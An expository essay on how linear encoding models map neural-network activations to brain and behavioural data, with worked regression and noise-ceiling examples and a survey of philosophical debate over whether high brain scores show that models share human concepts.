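# What linear encoding-model fits can and cannot show about shared concepts

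## How a linear encoding model is fitted and scored

A linear encoding model uses a weighted sum of numbers describing a stimulus to predict how a person or an animal will respond to it. The response can be activity in part of the brain or a judgment about which pictures look alike. For a long time, neuroscientists designed these numbers themselves, using measures such as the energy in each frequency band of a sound. Since 2014, many have instead taken the numbers from inside an artificial neural network. They show the same photograph or sentence to a person and to the network, then look for weights that predict the person's brain activity from the network's internal activity.

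When the predictions are good, researchers commonly conclude that the network and the brain represent the world in similar ways. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) present their scores for Meta's image model DINOv3 as part of an account of how networks "come to see the world as humans do". Judging such a conclusion requires some knowledge of how the score is produced, which is mostly by ordinary regression.

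### Two tables with matching rows

Experimenters present a set of stimuli, often hundreds or thousands of photographs, sentences or film clips, and record the brain's response to each one. Electrodes in or on the brain record electrical activity from nearby neurons. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes slowly in response to neural activity, and records one number at each time point for each voxel, a small cube of tissue.

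Good recordings take many hours. In the data used in *Fractional ridge regression* (2020), one participant viewed 10,000 images three times each over 40 scan sessions. Each showing took four seconds, for a total of about 33 hours. The voxels were 1.8 mm across.

Researchers usually reduce the recording to one number per stimulus for each voxel or electrode. Raugel and colleagues use the fMRI signal 5.5 seconds after each image appears because the blood response is delayed. Film has no gaps between stimuli, so *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) includes time lags of 2, 4 and 6 seconds between the clip and the brain signal.

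The researchers then run the same stimuli through the AI model. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each unit in a layer outputs a number called its activation. The researchers choose one layer and save its activations for every stimulus as the features. They do not train the network any further.

xcorr's *How can a neural network be like the brain?* describes the problem as a comparison of two tables. Each row of the table $X$ holds the network's activations for one stimulus, and the same row of $Y$ holds the brain's responses to it. The tables have equal numbers of rows, but $X$ may have thousands of columns for units and $Y$ hundreds of thousands for voxels. The tables don't show which unit goes with which voxel, so the regression has to link them.

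### Fitting the weights

For a single voxel, the predicted response to stimulus $i$ is

$$\hat{y}_i = w_1 x_{i1} + w_2 x_{i2} + \dots + w_p x_{ip},$$

where $x_{i1}$ to $x_{ip}$ are the activations of the layer's $p$ units and each $w$ is a weight that the fit must find. (A constant term drops out if every column has its average subtracted first.) Each voxel gets its own $p$ weights, which is why Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, speak of a separate model for every voxel. Researchers also tend to fit each participant separately, so that, as *From Contrasts to Representations* points out, every further person serves as a replication.

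The textbook way to find the weights is least squares, which minimizes the summed squared error $\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$. In matrix form, the solution is $w = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$. Least squares works well when there are many more stimuli than features. Holdgraf, Rieger and colleagues (2017), in *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology*, give a rule of thumb of at least ten data points per feature.

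When the features come from an AI model, they outnumber the stimuli. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses* uses roughly 78,000 features for each stimulus, far more than the number of stimuli anyone can show in a scanner. As a result, the inverse in the formula does not exist, and infinitely many sets of weights fit the recorded responses exactly, including the noise.

With one image and two units, many pairs of weights fit the data exactly. If both units have activation 1 and the voxel's response is 3.2, weights of 3.2 and 0 give exactly that response, as do 0 and 3.2, or 100 and −96.8. For a new image with activations 2 and 0, these three pairs predict 6.4, 0 and 200, and the data give no reason to prefer any of them.

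Ridge regression settles the matter by charging for large weights. It minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2,$$

and the solution is

$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets how heavily large weights count. For any $\lambda$ above zero the inverse exists and there is exactly one answer. In the one-image case with $\lambda = 1$, both weights come out at 1.07. The prediction for the training image drops to 2.13, short of the true 3.2, but the wild solutions are gone. Accepting some error on the training data in exchange for steadier weights is the whole bargain.

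The ridge penalty shrinks some weights more than others. Along each principal direction of the activations (a pattern of units rising and falling together), ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$, where $s^2$ is the sum of squares of the activations along that direction over the training stimuli. Patterns that vary strongly across stimuli keep nearly all of their weight, while those that vary weakly lose most of it. A feature that varies only weakly in a layer may therefore add little to the prediction, even if the brain responds to it strongly.

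The lasso and partial least squares are alternatives to ridge regression. The lasso penalises the absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them close to zero, while partial least squares limits the number of components the mapping may use. The choice of method doesn't seem to matter much, at least for fMRI. Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)*, cite earlier work by Wehbe and colleagues in which different penalties gave similar results, provided the researchers tuned the penalty strength separately for each voxel.

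### Scoring the predictions

A model with thousands of adjustable weights can fit its training data without capturing anything general, so researchers have to score it on stimuli not used in the fit. In cross-validation, they divide the stimuli into, say, five groups, fit the weights on four, predict the responses to the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test set once. Moments close together in a recording resemble each other, and Holdgraf and colleagues warn that splitting neighbouring moments between the training and test sets inflates the score.

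The penalty $\lambda$ also needs a value, and choosing the one that does best on the test stimuli would bias the test score upward. Researchers therefore split the training data again, try a range of values on this inner split, and keep the best one before turning to the test stimuli. This procedure is called nested cross-validation. The ranges are very wide; Raugel and colleagues, for example, try ten values between 1 and 100 million.

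Two statistics then compare prediction with measurement. Pearson's correlation $r$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two rise and fall together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})(\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}},$$

where the bars stand for averages. The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, compares the model's squared error with the error from simply guessing the average every time:

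$$R^2 = \frac{E_{\text{average}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{average}}}.$$

Here $E_{\text{model}}$ is the sum of the squared gaps between the measured responses and the model's predictions, and $E_{\text{average}}$ is the same sum when every prediction is the average of the measured responses.

An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than predicting the average. For an ordinary least-squares fit, $R^2$ equals $r$ squared on the training data. On held-out data the two generally differ, and $R^2$ can be negative.

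A made-up example with two units, one voxel and eight images illustrates all of this. The model is fitted on four of the images, and every number is a deviation from an average, so responses can be negative.

| Training image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Voxel response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3.2 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| C | −1 | 1 | −1.2 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −2.8 |

Here $X^\top X$ is 4 times the identity matrix, and $X^\top y$ is (8, 4). Least squares divides $X^\top y$ by 4 and gives weights of 2 and 1. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ divides it by 5 and gives 1.6 and 0.8. The other four images are the test set.

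| Test image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Predicted, $\lambda = 0$ | Predicted, $\lambda = 1$ | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3.2 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 3 |
| G | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.8 | −2 |
| H | −2 | 0 | −4 | −3.2 | −2 |

The correlation is 0.69 with either set of weights. $R^2$ is exactly 0 without the penalty and 0.30 with it. The penalty shrank both weights by the same factor, which changes $R^2$ but not $r$. (With real activations the shrinkage is uneven, so $r$ changes as well.) A penalty of 4 would raise $R^2$ to 0.47, but the inner split exists to prevent choosing a penalty for that reason. If the scanner's baseline had drifted so that every measured test value was 3 higher, $r$ would still be 0.69, but $R^2$ for the ridge predictions would fall to −1.70. A result reported as $r$ therefore leaves out errors of scale and offset that $R^2$ would include.

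To get a model's score from each voxel's $r$, researchers average over voxels, then usually over participants, and often divide by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score possible with such noisy data. The result is generally called linear predictivity, or a brain score when the responses are neural. The score depends heavily on how one averages. For DINOv3, Raugel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.45 at the best voxel and 0.09 on average across voxels.

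### Decoding and comparisons of geometry

Decoding predicts the stimulus from brain activity. Holdgraf and colleagues explain that the regression is mathematically the same as in encoding, with inputs and outputs swapped, but suits different purposes. A decoder can combine many voxels or electrodes to reconstruct the sound a person heard or to steer a robotic arm. An encoding model is used to test how much of each voxel's activity a description of the stimulus accounts for.

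Another family of methods fits no weights and instead compares representational geometry, the pattern of distances between a system's responses to different stimuli. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) builds a table for each system that records how differently it responds to the two stimuli in every pair, then correlates the two tables. If a brain responds similarly to a cat and a dog but very differently to a cat and a lorry, a network with the same pattern scores high, regardless of which units produce it.

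Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, give the linear version as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries and each column has its average subtracted. It amounts to measuring how well the network's table of similarities between stimuli lines up with the brain's. The result lies between 0 and 1.

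Regression can give almost no weight to a unit that doesn't help predict the brain, whereas RSA and CKA in their plain forms count every unit without reweighting it. A network can therefore predict a brain area well even if its overall arrangement of the stimuli is quite different from the brain area's. People choose between these methods partly out of habit. According to xcorr, human neuroscience settled on RSA and single-cell work on regression, partly so that scores would be comparable across papers.

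### Fitting to human judgments

The same idea works for behavioral data as well as brain scans. In the THINGS odd-one-out task, a person sees photographs of three objects and picks the one least like the others. Hebart and colleagues collected 4.7 million such choices over 1,854 photographs. The photographs can form about a billion different triplets, so the dataset covers less than half a percent of them.

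A choice among three pictures is not a number that a weighted sum can predict directly. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, follow a method from Muttenthaler and colleagues that takes a detour through similarity. They collect the activations of a vision model's final representational layer in a table $X$, multiply it by a matrix of adjustable weights $W$, and compute the similarity of every pair of images as the inner product of their transformed activations:

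$$S = (XW)(XW)^\top.$$

The model's choice in a triplet is the image left over once the most similar pair has been set aside. To allow for the fact that people vary, a softmax function turns the similarities into probabilities. The chance of picking image $a$ out of $a$, $b$ and $c$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}},$$

where $T$ controls how random the choices are. If a dog and a wolf have similarity 3, a dog and a chair 1, and a wolf and a chair 0, then with $T = 1$ the model picks the chair 84% of the time, the wolf 11% and the dog 4%.

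Fitting adjusts $W$ to make the choices people made as probable as possible, again with a penalty. Avitan and Golan use a penalty that pulls $W$ toward a multiple of the identity matrix, which leaves the layer's own geometry intact. They avoid ridge regression's penalty, which pulls the weights toward zero, because they found that a strong one can leave the model worse than it was before fitting. They test each fitted model on images that were not used to fit it.

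Setting $W$ to the identity matrix gives a zero-shot comparison, in which the unmodified activations are used to predict people's choices. Fitting $W$ is called linear probing. This fit is very flexible, since $W$ has a million weights for a layer with 1,000 units. It also changes the whole similarity structure, whereas a voxel's weights affect only that voxel. The score is the share of choices predicted correctly. Random guessing gets a third of them right, and two people who judge the same triplet agree only about two thirds of the time.

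### From monkey cortex to language models

Current work goes back to two papers from 2014. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte compared networks with human fMRI data using RSA. Yamins, Hong and colleagues, in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, used regression to predict electrode recordings. They showed two macaques 5,760 images of objects such as boats, chairs and faces, placed on unrelated backgrounds, and recorded from 168 sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the highest area of the pathway that supports object recognition. For each site, they fitted a weighted sum of a network's outputs, which they called a "synthetic neuron", and tested it on new images.

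They did this for thousands of candidate networks and found that the better a network categorised objects, the better it predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons. The correlation was 0.78 among the networks they had optimised for categorisation, without using neural data. They then built a stronger network whose top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT (the part of the response that repeats when the same image is shown again), nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below it best predicted responses in V4, the area that feeds IT.

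Yamins and colleagues tested whether category labels alone could predict the IT sites as well as the network did. A hypothetical observer given every category label predicted the sites better than chance but clearly worse than the network. The network's fit therefore reflected something beyond category membership, but the comparison doesn't identify what.

Later studies, which *STSBench* summarises, found that early layers of such networks predict responses in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and that later layers predict responses in V4 and IT. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) turned the comparison into a benchmark that ranks object-recognition networks by how brain-like they are. Yamins and colleagues had drawn their conclusions from trends across thousands of networks, but people could now use the score to rank each new network.

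In 2019 Toneva and Wehbe used ridge regression to predict fMRI voxels from the layers of language models. They scored the predictions with a classification test on several snapshots at a time, because fMRI data are so noisy that the test would do little better than chance on a single snapshot. In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) brought the benchmarking approach to 43 language models and three sets of brain recordings, in which people read passages, read single sentences word by word, or listened to stories. They fitted each layer on 80% of the stimuli, correlated its predictions with the responses to the other 20%, and repeated this five times with different splits. A model's score was its best layer's score divided by the noise ceiling.

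The best models reached nearly 100% of the ceiling on the two reading datasets, though others have since disputed this result. GPT2-xl, the best model overall, reached 32% on the stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word also scored higher, but scores did not rise with performance on any other language task the team tried. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded from this that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language.

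The method has changed little since then. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) applies it to vision-language models, which take in both images and text. The paper uses ridge regression, an 80/20 split and a Pearson correlation for each voxel. It then uses the scores for early visual cortex to explain why some of these models resist sycophantic manipulation, which is pressure to agree with a user who is wrong.

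## What it would mean to share a concept, and how a good fit is supposed to show it

Scores like these can back a modest conclusion or a very ambitious one. Suppose a model's activations predict a voxel that responds more to animals than to objects. Someone might conclude that the model has the concept "animate", and could mean any of five things by it. From weakest to strongest, they are:

- Linear readability: a weighted sum of the model's activations reproduces whatever drives the brain's response.
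- Two-way prediction: a weighted sum of brain responses also reproduces the model's activations, so neither system holds much that the other lacks.
- Matching geometry: the distances between stimuli agree in the two systems, with no fitted weights to stretch or shrink anything.
- Matching units: single units in the model respond like single neurons or voxels in the brain.
- Matching use: the model sorts new cases as people do, and does with the category what people do with it, such as expecting an animal to move by itself.

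A one-way fit from model to brain directly tests only linear readability. It doesn't test whether the brain can predict the model. Its weights can distort the geometry and blend units, and it doesn't measure how the model later uses the information.

When matches are perfect, each stronger claim, up to matching units, implies the weaker ones. If units pair off one to one, the distances between stimuli agree. If the distances agree, one set of activations is a rotated or mirrored copy of the other, and each predicts the other linearly. With the partial scores that real data give, any of these implications can fail. Matching use is somewhat separate, because two systems could use a category identically and still have very different units.

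### Three models and one voxel

A hypothetical voxel responds only to whether a stimulus is animate, with a response of 1 to animals and −1 to objects. Model A has one unit for "animate" and one for "size". Model B also has two units, but one encodes the sum of those two properties and the other encodes their difference.

| Image | Voxel | Model A (animate, size) | Model B (sum, difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
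| Elephant | 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Mouse | 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 2 |
| Lorry | −1 | −1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| Cup | −1 | −1, −1 | −2, 0 |

Weights of 1 and 0 on model A reproduce the voxel exactly. So do weights of ½ and ½ on model B.

Each of Model C's thousand units mixes "animate" with one of 500 other properties, such as size, texture or brightness. Each of these properties appears in two units, added to "animate" in one and subtracted from it in the other. Averaging all thousand units cancels the other properties and leaves "animate". All three models therefore predict the voxel perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1.

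The models differ much more on the other claims. Only model A has a unit that behaves like the voxel. Each unit in model B correlates with the voxel at 0.71. The same is true of each unit in model C if the other properties vary as much as "animate" does and independently of it. In the reverse direction, the voxel accounts for half the variance of each model's units on average, because every model also carries information that the voxel lacks.

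Model C's geometry differs from that of the other two. In models A and B, changing only an image's animacy moves it exactly as far as changing only its size. In model C, changing animacy moves it about 22 times as far as changing size, because animacy affects all thousand units and size affects two. But we can't use geometry to distinguish A from B, because B's axes are A's rotated by 45 degrees and stretched equally, which leaves all relative distances unchanged. RSA on the four images gives both models the same correlation with the voxel, 0.5.

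Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, warn against concluding that the brain represents a model's features just because the model predicts well, a mistake they call the "feature fallacy", using Diedrichsen's term. Many sets of features span the same space, and without a penalty on the weights they all make equivalent predictions. With a ridge penalty, fewer sets are equivalent, but there are still infinitely many. Models A and B are such a pair. Once the penalty is adjusted for B's larger scale, ridge regression gives the same predictions from both on any data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas conclude that one model's success constrains theory only weakly and that researchers have to compare many models.

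A perfect fit does not show that the model uses the concept. Model A might be a parcel-sorting system whose output depends only on its size unit. Its "animate" unit would still predict the voxel perfectly.

### From the score to the concept

An argument that starts from a high score and ends at a shared concept needs at least five premises:

1. The score is near its ceiling, so the model captures most of what repeats in the brain's response.
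2. The property of interest earns the score, rather than something that varies along with it.
3. Models unlike the brain would not earn the same score.
4. The fitted mapping adds little, so the match was already present in the activations.
5. Systems with matching representations have matching concepts.

If all five hold, the model has the concept that people have.

The score shows only how close the model's predictions come to the ceiling, and only if the ceiling is right. The other premises can fail while the score stays high. Animals in photographs tend to have curved outlines and to stand on grass, so a model that detects curves and grass could predict the response of an "animate" voxel without representing the category. In model C the animacy signal exists only as a sum over a thousand units, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the regression found that signal or assembled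 it. The claim that matching representations imply matching concepts is philosophical, and brain recordings cannot settle it.

A defender can have some doubt about each premise, but the doubts add up. Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would have only a 33% chance that all of them are true.

### The charge of affirming the consequent

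Published versions of the argument are usually much shorter. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) collected statements from the literature and rewrote them in formal logic. They found this pattern: if a model correlates with human behavior or brain data, it does what humans do; this model correlates; so it does what humans do. The argument is valid, but they think its first premise is false and that hardly anyone would defend it if asked.

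They think researchers are entitled to claim only that if a model does what people do, it will correlate with human data. Inferring from the correlation that the model does what people do is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it rained because the street is wet.

They reject the first conditional because of multiple realizability, the principle that very different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. For example, a clockwork clock and a digital clock can show the same time on identical faces, but opening the digital one would reveal nothing about the gears in the other.

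Guest and Martin also point to a double standard: researchers treat correlating with people as implying doing what people do only when this favours the model. If the implication held, a model that plainly does something else could not correlate with people. Image models plainly do something else when a change of pixels too small for people to notice makes them label a panda as a gibbon. Yet researchers don't conclude from such failures that the model never correlated with human data. They usually propose different training or an extra mechanism.

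Guest and Martin don't deny that neural networks are useful to brain science. They want researchers to first say which mechanism a model is meant to capture, then treat correlation as a test of that proposal.

### The score as evidence

The obvious reply is that few researchers intend a deduction. Doctors infer an infection from a positive test, even though the logic runs from infection to test result, and they are right to do so if few healthy people test positive. On this reading a high score raises the probability of a claim without proving it, and Bayes' rule says by how much. With $H$ for the claim that the model is brain-like in the relevant sense and $E$ for a high score,

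$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}.$$

Suppose the claim starts with a probability of 0.2, and a brain-like model would score high 95% of the time. If unlike models also score high 80% of the time, the probability after seeing a high score is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.2}{0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.19}{0.83} \approx 0.23.$$

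The score has barely moved it. If unlike models score high only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.19/0.27, or about 0.70.

The answer depends mostly on how often the wrong models do well. Raising the hit rate from 95% to 100% in the unfavourable case would lift the answer only from 0.23 to 0.24. The answer also depends on which claim $H$ stands for. If $H$ is "this model has a unit for animacy" and the candidates are models A, B and C with equal odds, a perfect score leaves the probability at one third, where it began. If $H$ is instead a claim about linear readability, the same score is close to decisive.

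Guest and Martin anticipate some of this. They accept that "may" can make the argument probabilistic, but they hold that probabilities don't rescue a premise that is never true. They likewise argue that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent and works only when there are good explanations to choose from, which brain science may not yet have. In an example they borrow from the philosopher John Norton, measuring the melting point of one sample of a chemical element tells us about all samples, but measuring one piece of wax doesn't tell us about all wax, because waxes differ in composition. Nobody yet knows whether networks and brains are alike in the way that samples of an element are.

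In Bayesian terms, these are mostly complaints that nobody has established the prior or how often dissimilar models score high. This complaint is fair, and it is more useful than the charge of fallacy because experiments can answer it.

Defenders have argued that the rate is low. In the second part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins adapt the "no-miracles" argument for scientific realism, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They compare predicting neurons with Watson and Crick's work on DNA, where the observed X-ray pattern was very likely if the molecule was a double helix and very unlikely if its structure was very different. They argue that neurons are similarly hard to predict. Engineers trained the networks on labelled photographs, without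 any neural data, so the networks' success at predicting neurons would be a wild coincidence unless they were deeply similar to the brain.

Cao and Yamins support this with controls that predicted neurons less well than the matching layer of a trained deep network did. These controls included untrained networks, shallower networks, layers that correspond to other brain areas, and real neurons from other brain areas.

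The controls do show that not every network gets a high score. They are less informative about the rivals that matter most, which are networks that recognise objects well but do it differently from the brain. An untrained network is unlike the brain, but it is also bad at recognising objects. Cao and Yamins also stress that there are many orders of magnitude more ways to get the predictions wrong than right. That is true of arbitrary models, but researchers choose among capable networks that have learned from similar photographs. How often a rival of this kind scores best has to be measured, and researchers have since estimated it using networks whose workings they already knew.

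### When a model explains

The no-miracles argument is one half of a larger defence. Philosophers of science who follow Carl Craver separate phenomenal models, which describe and predict, from explanatory ones, which identify the parts and activities that produce the phenomenon. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) applies this distinction to the question of what language models can explain. David Kaplan and Craver's model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M, requires an explanatory model's variables to correspond to parts of the real mechanism and its mathematical dependencies to correspond to causal relations among those parts.

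Cao and Yamins (2021), in the first part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that a network need not fail the test just because its units have no counterparts among individual neurons, since neuroscientists already work with abstractions. Neuroscientists average spikes over time and trials, and they often describe a neuron as a weighted sum of inputs followed by a simple nonlinear step, which is also how a network's unit works. Cao and Yamins therefore extend the test into one they call 3M++. It requires a "runnable" model, which takes in the raw stimulus and produces the behavior, and a model-to-brain mapping of the same kind that aligns one animal's brain with another's.

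The requirement that a model run is demanding. A diagram with one box for each brain area can't sort photographs, so a model that can must include enough detail to do it. The mapping condition at least partly addresses the problem raised by the clocks. In principle, a network with one enormous layer can imitate a deep network's outputs, but Cao and Yamins argue that it would fail 3M++ because no permitted mapping would line up its internal parts with the brain's successive areas.

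They also have a mathematical reason for allowing linear maps. If an invertible linear map turns one area's responses into another's, a linear decoder performs equally well on both, whatever the task. For example, any straight boundary that separates animals from objects in model A has a counterpart in model B. But this is guaranteed only if the map is invertible, which a one-way fit doesn't test. We can't recover model C's thousand units from the voxel, or model A's size unit.

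Cao and Yamins point out that linear maps don't preserve the share of neurons with a given preference. In parts of IT cortex, for example, a large fraction of neurons prefer faces, and a linear map can raise or lower that fraction in ways no real brain would show. By their own account, then, linear predictivity is too loose to establish that units match.

### Information that a neuron could use

Linear readability may be the weakest of the five claims, but it can be seriously defended as a notion of representation. The eye's output already contains all the information the visual system will get about a photograph. Yet no simple rule applied to the retina's activity would separate cats from dogs in general, because changes in pose, lighting and position mix the two groups' activity patterns. Later areas only rearrange this information, so that a weighted sum can pick out the category, and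 a single neuron computes roughly that kind of sum from its inputs.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe information as "explicit" when a downstream neuron could read it out directly. *Three types of remapping with linear decoders*, a paper about how populations of neurons change their codes, gives the same biological reason for using a linear readout. On this view, a good fit is meaningful because the mapping is restricted to weighted sums. A powerful nonlinear mapping could do the untangling itself and would find the category even in the retina's responses.

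The defence needs a test on new examples. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that a decoder trained on one photograph of a cat and one of a dog should succeed even from retinal activity if it is tested on the same two photographs. Only success with different cats and dogs suggests that the brain area separates the categories.

An encoding fit takes a weighted sum of the model's units, so the downstream reader would be a unit in the model's next layer. A good score shows that such a unit could pick up whatever drives the voxel, but not that any unit does. Most of the philosophical criticism concerns this difference.

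Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue against the "decoder's dictum", the claim that if information can be decoded from neural activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents it. On their fairly undemanding notion of representation, an internal state must carry information and play a role in the system because of that information. Decoding establishes that the state carries information. They call linear decoders "informationally greedy" because they will use any difference between two conditions, including differences the brain never uses.

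Their best evidence comes from areas that neuroscientists already understand. Linear decoders can decode the tilt of a striped pattern from fMRI voxels in V1, and V1 neurons do code for tilt. But a typical voxel is too coarse to resolve the columns of neurons that code for it, and researchers still disagree about what the decoder picks up. It could be uneven sampling of the columns, a bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or a response to the pattern's edges. Motion is an even harder case, because in one study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, decoding accuracy was 86% in V1 but 65% in V5, the area that specialises in motion.

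Linking decoded information to behavior gives some evidence that the brain uses it. In another study that Ritchie and colleagues discuss, information about an object's shape could be decoded from both early visual cortex and the lateral occipital cortex, a region further along the visual pathway. Only the lateral occipital cortex showed a stronger pattern on trials that people got right, which suggests that people relied on the information there. Ritchie and colleagues consider this evidence valuable but insufficient, because a region can carry information that correlates with what the brain uses even if the brain doesn't get it from that region.

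The same problem arises inside AI models. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which applies neuroscience methods to networks, says the main criticism of decoding is that the decoded features may lack a causal link to the system's function. *Lessons From Deep Neural Networks for Studying the Coding Principles* adds that experimenters judge a decoder against chance, which depends on how many categories they give it. Because they can't know every category that a region distinguishes, they can't know the true baseline, and a decoder can make a network seem to represent more than it does.

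Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, apply the objection to encoding fits. The units a regression combines may not matter to how the network recognises objects, and two systems can share variance that is irrelevant to the task. The parcel sorter with its unused "animate" unit is an extreme case.

These objections show that the linear notion, though it may still be useful, describes only what information is available to a system. Evidence that the system uses that information has to come from elsewhere, for instance from changing the activations and seeing how the output changes.

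Having a concept arguably takes still more. A person with the concept "animate" can apply it to a jellyfish seen for the first time, judge that a walking toy dog is not animate, and infer that the jellyfish can die. A weighted sum that separates animals from objects in a set of test photographs does none of this. Some philosophers would reply that concepts are just patterns of use, so a model that did all these things would have the concept whatever its units looked like. The evidence would then be how the model sorts and reasons, and a brain score would add little.

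### What a low score shows

A low score can result from too few stimuli, noisy recordings or a badly chosen penalty. If the fit had enough reliable data to detect a linear relation of the expected size, a low score counts against linear readability in the layer tested. Such a score also counts against two-way prediction, matching geometry and matching units, since each of these would have produced a good fit.

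A low score doesn't show that the information is missing. Suppose the voxel responded with 1 to the elephant and the cup, and −1 to the mouse and the lorry. That response is just animacy multiplied by size, and model A has a unit for each. Yet the best $R^2$ from any weighted sum of the two units is 0. A low score doesn't rule out matching use either, because a model could sort animals from objects exactly as people do while holding its information in a format that the regression can't use.

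Coarse measurement can hide information in the same way. Ritchie and colleagues describe a macaque comparison in which fMRI decoding failed to recover face identity from the anterior face areas, even though single-neuron recordings showed that those areas represent it strongly.

With the earlier numbers, a low score would cut the probability that a model is brain-like from 0.2 to about 0.06 if models unlike the brain score high 80% of the time, and to about 0.01 if they do so 10% of the time. Both figures assume that a truly similar model would almost always score high, which may be too strong an assumption. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one image network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Ridge regression predicted the intermediate layers of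 one copy from the same layers of another only moderately well. The copies matched closely just before each layer's nonlinear step, but the step itself made them differ. Including that step in the mapping improved the predictions substantially.

If similar systems reach a high score only 60% of the time, and dissimilar ones 10% of the time, a low score leaves the probability that two systems are similar at 0.10 instead of 0.01.

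## What a noise ceiling measures

The noise ceiling is the best score a model can get on a dataset. If someone sees the same photograph twice, the scanner records two different responses, and a model that receives only the photograph can't predict the difference. Because this variation sets the ceiling, a correlation of 0.3 can be a poor score on one dataset and the best possible score on another. Any claim that a model captures most of what repeats in the brain's response relies on an estimate of the ceiling, and researchers often get that estimate wrong.

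In *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019) count changes in attention and adaptation to the stimuli as noise, along with breathing and measurement error. Some of this noise is therefore real brain activity that the stimulus doesn't determine.

### From repeated trials to a ceiling

We model a voxel's response to stimulus $i$ on trial $j$ as $y_{ij} = s_i + e_{ij}$. The signal $s_i$ is the same on every trial. The noise $e_{ij}$ varies across trials and is independent of the signal and of the noise on other trials. The signal has variance $\sigma_s^2$ across stimuli, and the noise has variance $\sigma_e^2$. Averaging $n$ trials leaves the signal unchanged and reduces the noise variance to $\sigma_e^2/n$.

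The best prediction is the signal itself. Its covariance with the averaged response is $\sigma_s^2$, because the noise contributes nothing on average. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the highest possible correlation:

$$r_{\max} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}}.$$

*Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) proves that no prediction computed from the stimulus can exceed the noise ceiling. Such a prediction can covary with the response only through the signal, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that covariance to the product of the standard deviations of the prediction and the signal.

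Suppose the signal variance is 1, the noise variance is 4 and there are four trials. The noise variance of the average is 4/4 = 1, and the ceiling is $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71. A model with a raw correlation of 0.60 reaches 0.60/0.71 = 0.85 of the ceiling. It explains 36% of the variance in the averaged response. Only 50% of the variance in that response is explainable, so the model explains 0.36/0.50 = 72% of the explainable variance. A paper could report the same fit as 0.60, 0.85, 36% or 72%.

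The 0.85 is also the correlation the model's predictions would have with a noise-free recording of the signal. More trials would therefore raise both the raw score and the ceiling without changing their ratio. In this example, the ceiling is 0.45 with one trial and 0.98 with 100.

Ceilings in real data are often modest. The Natural Scenes Dataset contains fMRI responses from eight people who each viewed thousands of photographs, most of them repeatedly. For this dataset, *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) reports average ceilings of 0.45 for a single trial and 0.62 for the average of three trials, across voxels in the visual areas it used. For a voxel with a ceiling of 0.62, a perfect model would explain only 38% of the variance in the averaged responses.

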